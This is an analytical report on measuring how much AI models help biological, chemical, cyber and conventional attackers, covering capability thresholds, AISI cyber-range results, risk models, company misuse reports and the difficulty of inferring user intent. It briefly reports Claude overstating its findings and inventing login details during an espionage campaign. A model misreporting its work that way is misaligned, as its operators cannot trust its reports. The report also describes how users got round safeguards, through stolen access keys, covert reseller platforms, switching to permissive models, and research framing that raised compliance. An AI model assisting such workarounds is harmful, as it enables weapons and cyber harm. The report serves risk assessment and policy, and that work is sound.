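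There is even less evidence on how much models help chemical attackers. The planning trials and the Active Site trial all concerned biology, and Anthropic made biological weapons its main initial focus because an infection can spread far beyond its first target. A regulator assessing the chemical risk has to rely mostly on written tests and expert judgement.

### How developers turn evidence into thresholds

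A developer cannot wait for a perfect trial before releasing a model, but it can set a capability threshold, test each new model against it, and add safeguards when a model reaches it. How well this works depends largely on what the developer does when the tests are inconclusive.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model could help somebody make a weapon. But the model's scores had risen to the point where Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with a basic scientific education do so, and the company applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. This approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Under that rule, the Active Site trial would not have justified removing the safeguards, because its result allows for a 2.6-fold increase in success and so does not rule the danger out.

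By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document that covers the models' tests and safeguards. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Each threshold specifies an actor as well as a capability, which makes it much clearer what a test would have to show.

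In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold but not the higher one, CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. The company released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it was already using.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion on the higher threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In an independent commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research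 can apply for Mythos. A wrong conclusion would therefore matter most for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

It is harder to check a judgment that a model is below CB-2 than a judgment that it is above CB-1. Researchers can recruit hundreds of novices to test the lower threshold, but the higher one concerns people who are rare by definition. Anthropic therefore has to argue from the model's failures on difficult problems, and it acknowledged some uncertainty about Mythos 5.1. The company also sets the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the year's changes. Updating a definition as knowledge improves is reasonable, but an outsider comparing verdicts from before and after the update needs to know that the standard changed.

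Outside testing makes it less necessary to rely on a developer's word, though testers often work under time pressure. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct step up in biology. Anthropic similarly describes its own recent models as highly capable, with small gains in the latest versions.

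### AISI's findings of autumn 2026

Thresholds for chatbots may miss another route to expert-level capability, through the specialised biological AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and other molecules. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write that biosecurity researchers at first treated chatbots and these tools separately, expecting chatbots to "raise the floor" by helping novices and specialised tools to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts. They argue that AI agents that can write software could connect the two by modifying or building harmful tools for a user.

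AISI tested part of this in October 2026. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents some training data, a limited description of a published tool and a fixed budget of time and computing power. The agents had to rebuild the tool without internet access, and the researchers scored each copy on data the agents had not seen. The agents substantially reproduced some tools but had limited success with a highly complex one.

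Some of the original tools are open source, so an agent may have remembered their code from its training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked for this and found moderate evidence, which varied by agent. Whether an agent remembers a tool or reinvents it makes little difference to an attacker, but it matters for predicting how the agent will perform on other tools, because an agent that relies on memory will do worse on a tool whose code was never public.

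The finding matters for trusted access because if a developer restricts a sensitive tool to vetted users but publishes a detailed paper about it, a capable agent might let someone else rebuild it. But the test involved no human participants, so it measured what the agents can do, not how much a real user would gain.

On the same day, AISI also published work on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training by a user may undo its effects.

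### The dispute over hands-on skill

Biologists use "tacit knowledge" to mean know-how that instructions don't convey, such as how to recognise unhealthy cells by eye. Some people think the main obstacles for an untrained attacker are a lack of this knowledge and the difficulty of getting materials, and that a chatbot can do little about either. Their best evidence is the Active Site trial, in which models that beat experts on written tests barely changed how many novices finished the work, and participants preferred watching videos.

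In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse would need only foundational skills. An attacker's inexperience is therefore a weak defence.

Two trials give this some support. In Anthropic's small 2024 pilot, everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. But if novices can learn a skill from the internet, a model has less to add. The danger from untrained attackers may be greater than the first camp supposes, while the uplift from a model on that skill is small.

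*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND) presents the stronger challenge. It uses transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial to examine why participants failed, concentrating on one task with a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. By the trial's original count, 56 people with models got this step right but only 12 of them went on to succeed at the bench, so the others seemed to have failed for lack of hands-on skill.

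The notebooks showed that many of the 56 people had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had entered the final laboratory stage with a plan that could work. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of all 56. Much of what had looked like clumsiness was bad planning, and the models had frequently given bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

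This weakens the first camp's best evidence but doesn't reverse it. The 29 people who planned correctly may have been more able, so 41% could be too optimistic for the rest. Even among those 29, most failed in the lab. A model that gives better advice in a test has not been shown to help a novice finish the work. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find greater uplift, which is plausible but untested until somebody repeats the trial with current models. Forecasts in this field have a poor record, as specialists greatly overestimated the last result.

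Obtaining materials is a separate barrier, because better advice does not supply an attacker with controlled substances. Anthropic argues that this barrier has been falling too, as synthetic DNA gets cheaper and standard kits and equipment become easier to buy. Those changes come from the biotechnology market, so they would continue if AI progress stopped, and governments can act on them directly, for instance by having suppliers screen DNA orders. The Active Site trial did not test how much protection this barrier still provides, because its organisers supplied the materials.

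## How to measure what a model adds to cyberattacks and conventional attacks

Cyberattacks require no controlled materials or laboratory, so testers can build a realistic practice target, tell a model to break into it, and see whether it succeeds. They don't have to recruit novices for an eight-week study, as the Active Site biology trial did. But most of these tests measure a model working alone, whereas measuring uplift requires comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. Bombings and shootings are harder to simulate, so the evidence about them comes mostly from criminal cases and AI companies' records of their own users.

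### What a cyber range measures

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises like the ones in the Claude incidents. No model could complete expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each exercise tests one skill, while a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines.

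A cyber range tests a model on the whole sequence of an attack. Experts build a simulated network of machines and services, give the model a goal and some initial access, and leave it to work without help. They record whether it reaches the goal, how many steps it completes, and how much time and computing power it uses.

Long attacks are hard to complete because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one. If any failure ended the attempt, the model would finish about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore greatly increase the completion rate on a cyber range, although the effect is weaker in practice because a model can often retry a step.

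AISI said its early ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. A model that sets off many alerts can therefore get the same score as one that a security team would never have noticed.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The 32 steps in the example match a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems that control industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

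A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both ranges. By December, AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it.

| Results published (2026) | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
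| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

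With so few runs, small differences in the table, such as the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones, could easily be luck. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is far too large to be luck.

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long an expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a fixed computing budget, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raises the estimated yearly growth from less than threefold to almost sixfold.

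Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and the measure started to become less reliable. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed few humans on those tasks and relied partly on experts' guesses. A test that the best models pass completely can't measure how much better the next one is, which is one reason AISI needed harder ranges.

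### The Zero Energy result

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found their own way in, without human help, in every run that finished. A fault in the testing equipment cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs.

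*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were $429 and 42.6 hours. Some headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and a few compared that time with the five months people had spent building the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one.

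Several conditions made the range easier than a real company's network:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe the public versions.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded to them.
- The testers had turned off one set of built-in protections because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
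- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers had intended.

The error probably matters less than it first seems, because the models still had no login credentials, and The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began after the attacker had gained initial access. It weakens the claim that the models can break in from outside, but it affects the comparison with April less. According to Thesis9, AISI plans a version that tests the two starting points separately.

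The absence of defenders is a more serious gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection, separately from other skills. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the leap in AISI's results came from the skills its range measures, while evasion, the skill that matters most against an alert security team, barely improved.

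Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, and the same model beat it every time. Both findings can be right, since the targets were different and "hardened" has no agreed standard. A regulator who reads that a model can or can't defeat a hardened network should ask which protections were running.

Some features of the test could also make the models look weaker than they are, and Thesis9 quotes AISI's advice to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The range has no cloud systems and no real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in. Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance might also improve the results.

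### What a solo success says about uplift

Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That would be a severe limitation in biology, where a person has to carry out the model's advice in a lab, but it is less severe here because the models received only an objective and did the rest themselves. A user with no security training could have typed the same objective, so for that user the model's capability and the actor's capability are nearly the same.

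The cost supports the same conclusion. RAND's second tier of attacker, a single proficient person with up to $10,000, could pay for about 59 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost. An expert team might have got into the network without the model, which would mainly save them time and money.

The user would still need the model without its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on risky cybersecurity help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. Open-weight models are the more likely route, because anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's internal cyber tests, and the gap had narrowed by its later evaluation. AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the best models' more recent jumps.

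OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI's result supports the rating. But a capability rating doesn't measure how many people would use the capability to attack somebody. The best evidence for that is what attackers have already done.

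### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each attack.

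That percentage measures the model's share of the labour, not its uplift, which is how much more the group could achieve with it. If a model does 80% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five times as many operations, and at 90% ten times as many, but only if human labour was what limited the group. A state service may instead be short of good targets, or of analysts to read what it steals. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to use some of the time they had saved to check its work.

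### The cyber cases of September 2026

By September 2026, the same way of working had spread to every class of actor Anthropic investigated. Its report covers six cyber groups in detail.

| Actor, as Anthropic describes it | Main targets | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and drone-related, in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stolen email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
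| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | A technology provider, an airline, an energy company and several software companies | More than a terabyte of data from one victim, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations, including several governments' agencies | Students' personal data, and names, phone numbers and home addresses of a Southeast Asian country's citizens |
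| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which the actor sought at least $1.5 million |
| Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking fraudsters | People looking for cheap access to Claude | Stolen account details, which the group sold on |
| One French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) | 42 political, media and related organisations in Europe | Access to at least 14, and a hidden website for looking up people linked to a political movement |

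Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by speed, scale and depth. Speed is the easiest to see. One breach of a software company went from first access to bulk theft in a few hours. In another case, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The hacktivist is the best example of scale, since one person pursued 42 organisations and also built the search site. Depth is a looser idea, roughly how much an actor can find out and exploit once it has reached a target. The Russian group spent several days analysing stolen software for a drone's vision system and learned its design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

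None of these measures has a comparison group. Anthropic defines uplift here as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than it would have caused without it, but nobody can observe the same hacktivist attempting the same campaign unaided. Investigators have to rely on their sense of how many people such a job used to need. That judgement may be sound for the hacktivist, because one person rarely manages 14 intrusions and a software project alone. It is weaker for the Russian group, which was presumably capable of serious espionage already. Anthropic links that group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking operation.

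The report concludes that the main difference between criminal groups and state-backed ones is "no longer sophistication but intent". If this were right, it would affect what rules should target, because measuring capability would no longer help much to identify who was dangerous. But the cases support only the narrower claim that AI let a hacktivist, a criminal crew and a state group all run large campaigns with similar methods. Their targets were not equally difficult, and breaking into a political party's website is weak evidence that the same person could have broken into a defence ministry. A state also has intelligence officers who know what to do with stolen mail, and a model doesn't supply them.

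The report's findings give a reason not to treat automation as a measure of danger. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step. People also kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from what they stole. Automation mainly made each attack cheaper, which makes less valuable victims worth attacking.

Most of the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Some groups used Claude to find undocumented flaws, but Anthropic says no operation depended on an entirely new kind of technique. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The attackers all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, so we can't tell from these cases what they would have achieved with Anthropic's strongest models.

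### How far to trust a company's own cases

An AI company sees only what happens on its own services. If an attacker uses Claude for one stage and an open-weight model for the next, the company has a record of only the first stage. It has no record at all if the attacker uses only the open-weight model. Stolen accounts can also hide who is responsible for the activity the company does see. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other customers' access keys, which made the activity look as if it came from them.

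The selection of cases is a separate problem. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel examples and that they are not typical misuse. They are good evidence that something is possible, but not of how common it is or whether the average criminal gains anything. Any difference between the count of six groups and the number in an earlier report would reflect changes in what Anthropic detected and chose to publish as much as changes in crime.

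The company is also judging how much its own product contributed to a crime. It has an incentive to exaggerate, which makes the model look powerful and the investigators vigilant, and an incentive to play the contribution down, which protects sales. The conversations may also be misleading, because criminals boast. The energy company's attackers, for example, may have been exaggerating when they claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

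Outside evidence can confirm some of this. Microsoft's own July 2026 report on methods the Russian group used helps establish that the attacks happened, but it doesn't show how much Claude helped because only Anthropic has the conversations. Officials who receive Anthropic's intelligence may be able to check more than the public can.

Government agencies also see attacks that involve no Anthropic product. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said AI made attackers faster and more persistent and reduced their costs. It found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and it said their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. This fits well with Anthropic's description that AI has so far let attackers do more work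 for less money.

Three weeks earlier, officials had said that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often while leaving most of the newly discovered ones alone.

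### From a benchmark score to expected damage

A regulator who wants to compare this threat with others needs an estimate of damage, which neither cyber range results nor lists of cases provide. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such estimates with nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. They object that capability thresholds trigger safeguards without measuring risk, so nobody can say how much risk the safeguards remove or whether they are enough.

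Each model multiplies four factors:

Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers first use threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They divide the attack into stages to estimate the chance of success. Then they take a model's scores on two sets of cyber tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks of that difficulty.

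As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that without AI, 50 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of extortion four times a year. Each attempt must get through three stages, with chances of success of 50%, 40% and 50%, so 10% of the 200 attempts succeed. If each of those 20 successful attacks costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

Now suppose a new model can do a harder set of benchmark tasks, and the experts estimate its effect on the attackers. They expect 60 groups to make five attempts each. They raise the success rates for the first two stages to 60% and 50% and leave the third unchanged, so 15% of attempts succeed. They expect each success to cause $1.1 million in damage. That gives 45 successful attacks out of 300 and expected damage of $49.5 million. The total went up almost two and a half times, although no factor rose by more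 than half.

This lets a regulator compare safeguards. In the example, account checks that discouraged the ten extra groups would prevent $8.25 million of damage a year. A measure that brought the chance of success back to 10% would prevent $16.5 million, so it would be worth paying twice as much for.

The real models use ranges rather than single numbers. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range that probably contains the true value. A computer then draws a value for every factor, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible totals. That range can be very wide, because errors in the factors multiply just as increases do. If three of the factors are each 50% too high, the estimated damage is more than three times the true value.

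Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. A system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks would increase it significantly more. All four factors contributed, and AI didn't consistently favour either amateur or highly skilled attackers. This last result is some evidence against the common assumption that AI mainly helps the unskilled, though it rests on estimates rather than observed attacks.

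The weakest step is converting a benchmark score into a changed factor. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated estimates mostly matched the human ones on probabilities but gave less uplift in quantities, and therefore a lower total risk. If the humans were right, the risk models for the other eight scenarios may underestimate the risk.

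The risk models compare attackers who use AI with a baseline of attackers who barely use it, so they estimate the contribution of AI as a whole. A regulator deciding whether to allow one more AI model needs to know how much risk that model would add, which could be much less.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree. This is useful because two officials who both call a risk "high" may have very different numbers of attackers in mind, and they will find that out if they have to enter those numbers in a formula.

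### Conventional weapons and terrorist plots

The evidence on guns and explosives is thinner and consists almost entirely of observed use. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes six cases of conventional weapons development, one of which involved a rocket test that appears to have failed. These cases have the same problems of selection and self-assessment as Anthropic's cyber cases, and the rocket test adds another, because its outcome doesn't show how much the model helped. The failure doesn't prove that the model was useless, because the people involved might not have got as far as a test without it. A success wouldn't have proved that the model was essential either, since people built rockets long before chatbots existed.

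Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, has counted more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help. The count is useful because it shows that the problem extends beyond propaganda and doesn't depend on one company's records. But it measures uplift poorly, because a plotter who asked a chatbot for something any search engine would have found counts as much as one who could not have gone ahead without it. Investigators are also more likely to learn about a suspect's chatbot use when they have seized the suspect's phone, so careless plotters are probably over-represented.

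It is hard to isolate what a model added to an attack when the attacker also used other sources. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, whom they link to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about building an explosive rocket, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Even if this is true, it doesn't show what ChatGPT added to the videos. In the Active Site trial, novices with and without access to models named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

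CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", partly because terrorist groups prefer methods that already work. They are short of money and skilled people, and a failed experiment can expose the whole network to the police. Guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Most of the information a chatbot could give a plotter was already online, and the chatbot mainly makes it quicker to find and easier to follow. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or gets the logistics wrong, and better information does little to prevent these failures.

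The historical part of this argument is strong, but it could also justify more worry. CSIS observes that terrorists are bad at inventing technology but good at adopting it once it is cheap and widely available. Islamic State used ordinary social media more effectively than most governments did at the time. Chatbots are now cheap and widely available too, so caution about new technology gives terrorists little reason to avoid them. The history is a better reason to doubt that terrorists will use exotic weapons than to doubt that they will ask a chatbot to help plan a shooting.

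Guardrails may not stop them either. By late May 2026, the website Hugging Face offered almost 369,000 text-generating models for anyone to download, and CSIS notes that many independent developers have little incentive to add protections. A terrorist would have fewer useful choices than that, since many of the models are small or are variants of one another. But a plotter needs only one good enough model, and no company would see the conversation.

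The CSIS forecast is therefore consistent with the count of plots, because dozens of plotters can use AI without any of them attempting something that would have been impossible before. CSIS predicts that lower-level actors will become modestly more competent, and says that small improvements still matter where lone attackers are already a significant danger. This is the case in Sweden and the United States, whose security services consider lone attackers the most likely terrorist threat. Such attackers usually have no colleague to spot mistakes, and a chatbot can help with that even when it provides no information that isn't in a library.

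## How far a user's intent can be known

A chatbot that checks plans for mistakes will do so for a lone attacker as well as for a wedding planner, and the company that runs it sees only what each of them types. Developers and investigators have to estimate intent, the second factor in Singer's formula, from users' stated purpose, their identity and workplace, their requests over time and what they try to hide.

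In cybercrime, a user's intent is often clear, because a ransom demand leaves little doubt about purpose. Intent is much harder to infer in biology, because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a person can develop the weapon without threatening anyone.

### Five biology cases

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. As far as the company knows, no private firm had published such evidence before. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

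| Research | Reason for concern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain | The changes could make the virus more dangerous, and the work was to take place at a military research institute | Similar research could lead to vaccines and treatments |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A strain that spread easily between people could cause a pandemic | The results could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early |
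| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | The same knowledge could help somebody preserve or strengthen that ability | The proposal was to weaken a virus |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to optimise their molecules | Some of the molecules act on targets that cause paralysis | The stated aim was new painkillers and antidepressants |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme | The researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports | The researcher presented the work as largely medical |

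Anthropic banned the users, who were working scientists, although it wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm". The formal reason for banning the venom and toxin researchers was that they had used Claude from places where Anthropic offers no service. This rule let the company act without proving anything about their purpose, but a cancer researcher in the same place would have broken it too.

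Claude's contribution varied widely. Filters on the stronger models confined the bird flu researcher to the weakest ones, which Anthropic judged to have given mostly clerical help. In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, and the filters allowed it because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. The venom and toxin work was also largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new molecules.

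The chikungunya case is the best evidence of how little a ban may achieve. Anthropic's filter had already blocked the request for help with a grant application, but the mention of a military institute prompted the company to look further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days. The platform then sent biology questions to other, more permissive models, and the virus research continued. Claude helped edit its written results.

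Outside experts disagreed about what Anthropic had found. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber had read the report before its release, but his description goes well beyond what the company claimed. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. Another expert told her that the cases were compatible with legitimate scientists getting round a regional block to use tools their American and European colleagues already have.

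Koblentz's reading fits the published facts better. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) sensibly advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact, but it also takes the report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That is true of the extortionists and rocket builders elsewhere in the report, but the biology cases don't establish it, because nothing in them shows that anyone wanted harm.

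### What each kind of evidence is worth

An open statement that the user wants to hurt people is strong evidence of intent, unless it is fiction or a bad joke. A statement of good intentions is weak evidence because anyone can type one. One buyer in Anthropic's report said that some German-made sensors were for civilian biomedical work, while procuring other goods for Russian government and defence customers. Tech Against Terrorism found that models' compliance rose from 17% to 42% when only the stated reason for a request changed from causing harm to doing research. Anthropic observes that users who declare their malice are often unsophisticated. Looking for such declarations is therefore a reasonable way to catch some lone attackers, but it would probably miss a state laboratory.

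Knowing who a user is makes that person accountable and lets an investigator look up their record, but several people may share one account. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An accurate identity can also mislead. One extortionist in the report claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a check of their professional record would have made them look like a helpful security researcher.

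The chikungunya request stood out because of the user's institution. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, but that such work at a military institution was concerning. In Gounder's account, Koblentz replied that the American military also sponsors research on infectious diseases, to protect its troops. He added that all the viruses and other disease agents in the report already threaten public health somewhere, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A user's military affiliation is therefore a reason to ask more questions, though only weak evidence of a weapons programme.

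A long record of requests usually reveals more about a user's intent than any single request. The Russian buyer asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which all looked mundane. The purpose became clear because the buyer also had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the work as a way round European trade controls. Without the older conversations, an investigator would have seen only the mundane requests. Anthropic argues that companies therefore need to retain some data about use, which reduces users' privacy.

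Even a long record may show what somebody is doing but not why. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic could describe the planned experiments in detail but couldn't say what they were ultimately for.

How much concealment reveals about a user's intent depends on who else has a reason to hide. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to disguise their location, so a disguised location can't distinguish a weapons scientist there from a cancer researcher. Koblentz similarly says that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme but could also reflect scientists trying to reach the best available tools for their work and careers.

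Vague progress reports are more informative, because a regional block is no reason to hide a toxin's name from a report's readers, but they are still ambiguous. A scientist might obscure a result to protect a patent or an unpublished discovery, or because a funder demanded secrecy without explaining why.

### Biopreparat and researchers who do not know

Suppose an investigator could read a scientist's mind. This might still not reveal what the research was for, because the scientist might not know.

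The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, puts the programme at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large test site. Three ministries ran some of the facilities, and the others belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Biopreparat reported to a military directorate, but the country's large biotechnology industry, which made medicines and dietary supplements, gave it a plausible cover.

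Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, ran one of its institutes. In 1974 the defence ministry offered him a laboratory of his own, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists he could recruit. Officially it worked on vaccines and crop protection. According to Wright's obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), he realised he was part of a weapons programme only after the laboratory was running. If somebody had asked him in the early years what the laboratory was for, he could have sincerely given the wrong answer.

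Anthropic draws a historical parallel with Biopreparat, where it says most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. It cites Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, who described scientists learning the true purpose only after promotion into an inner circle. Alibek's account calls for some caution, since a defector has a reason to play down how much he and his colleagues knew.

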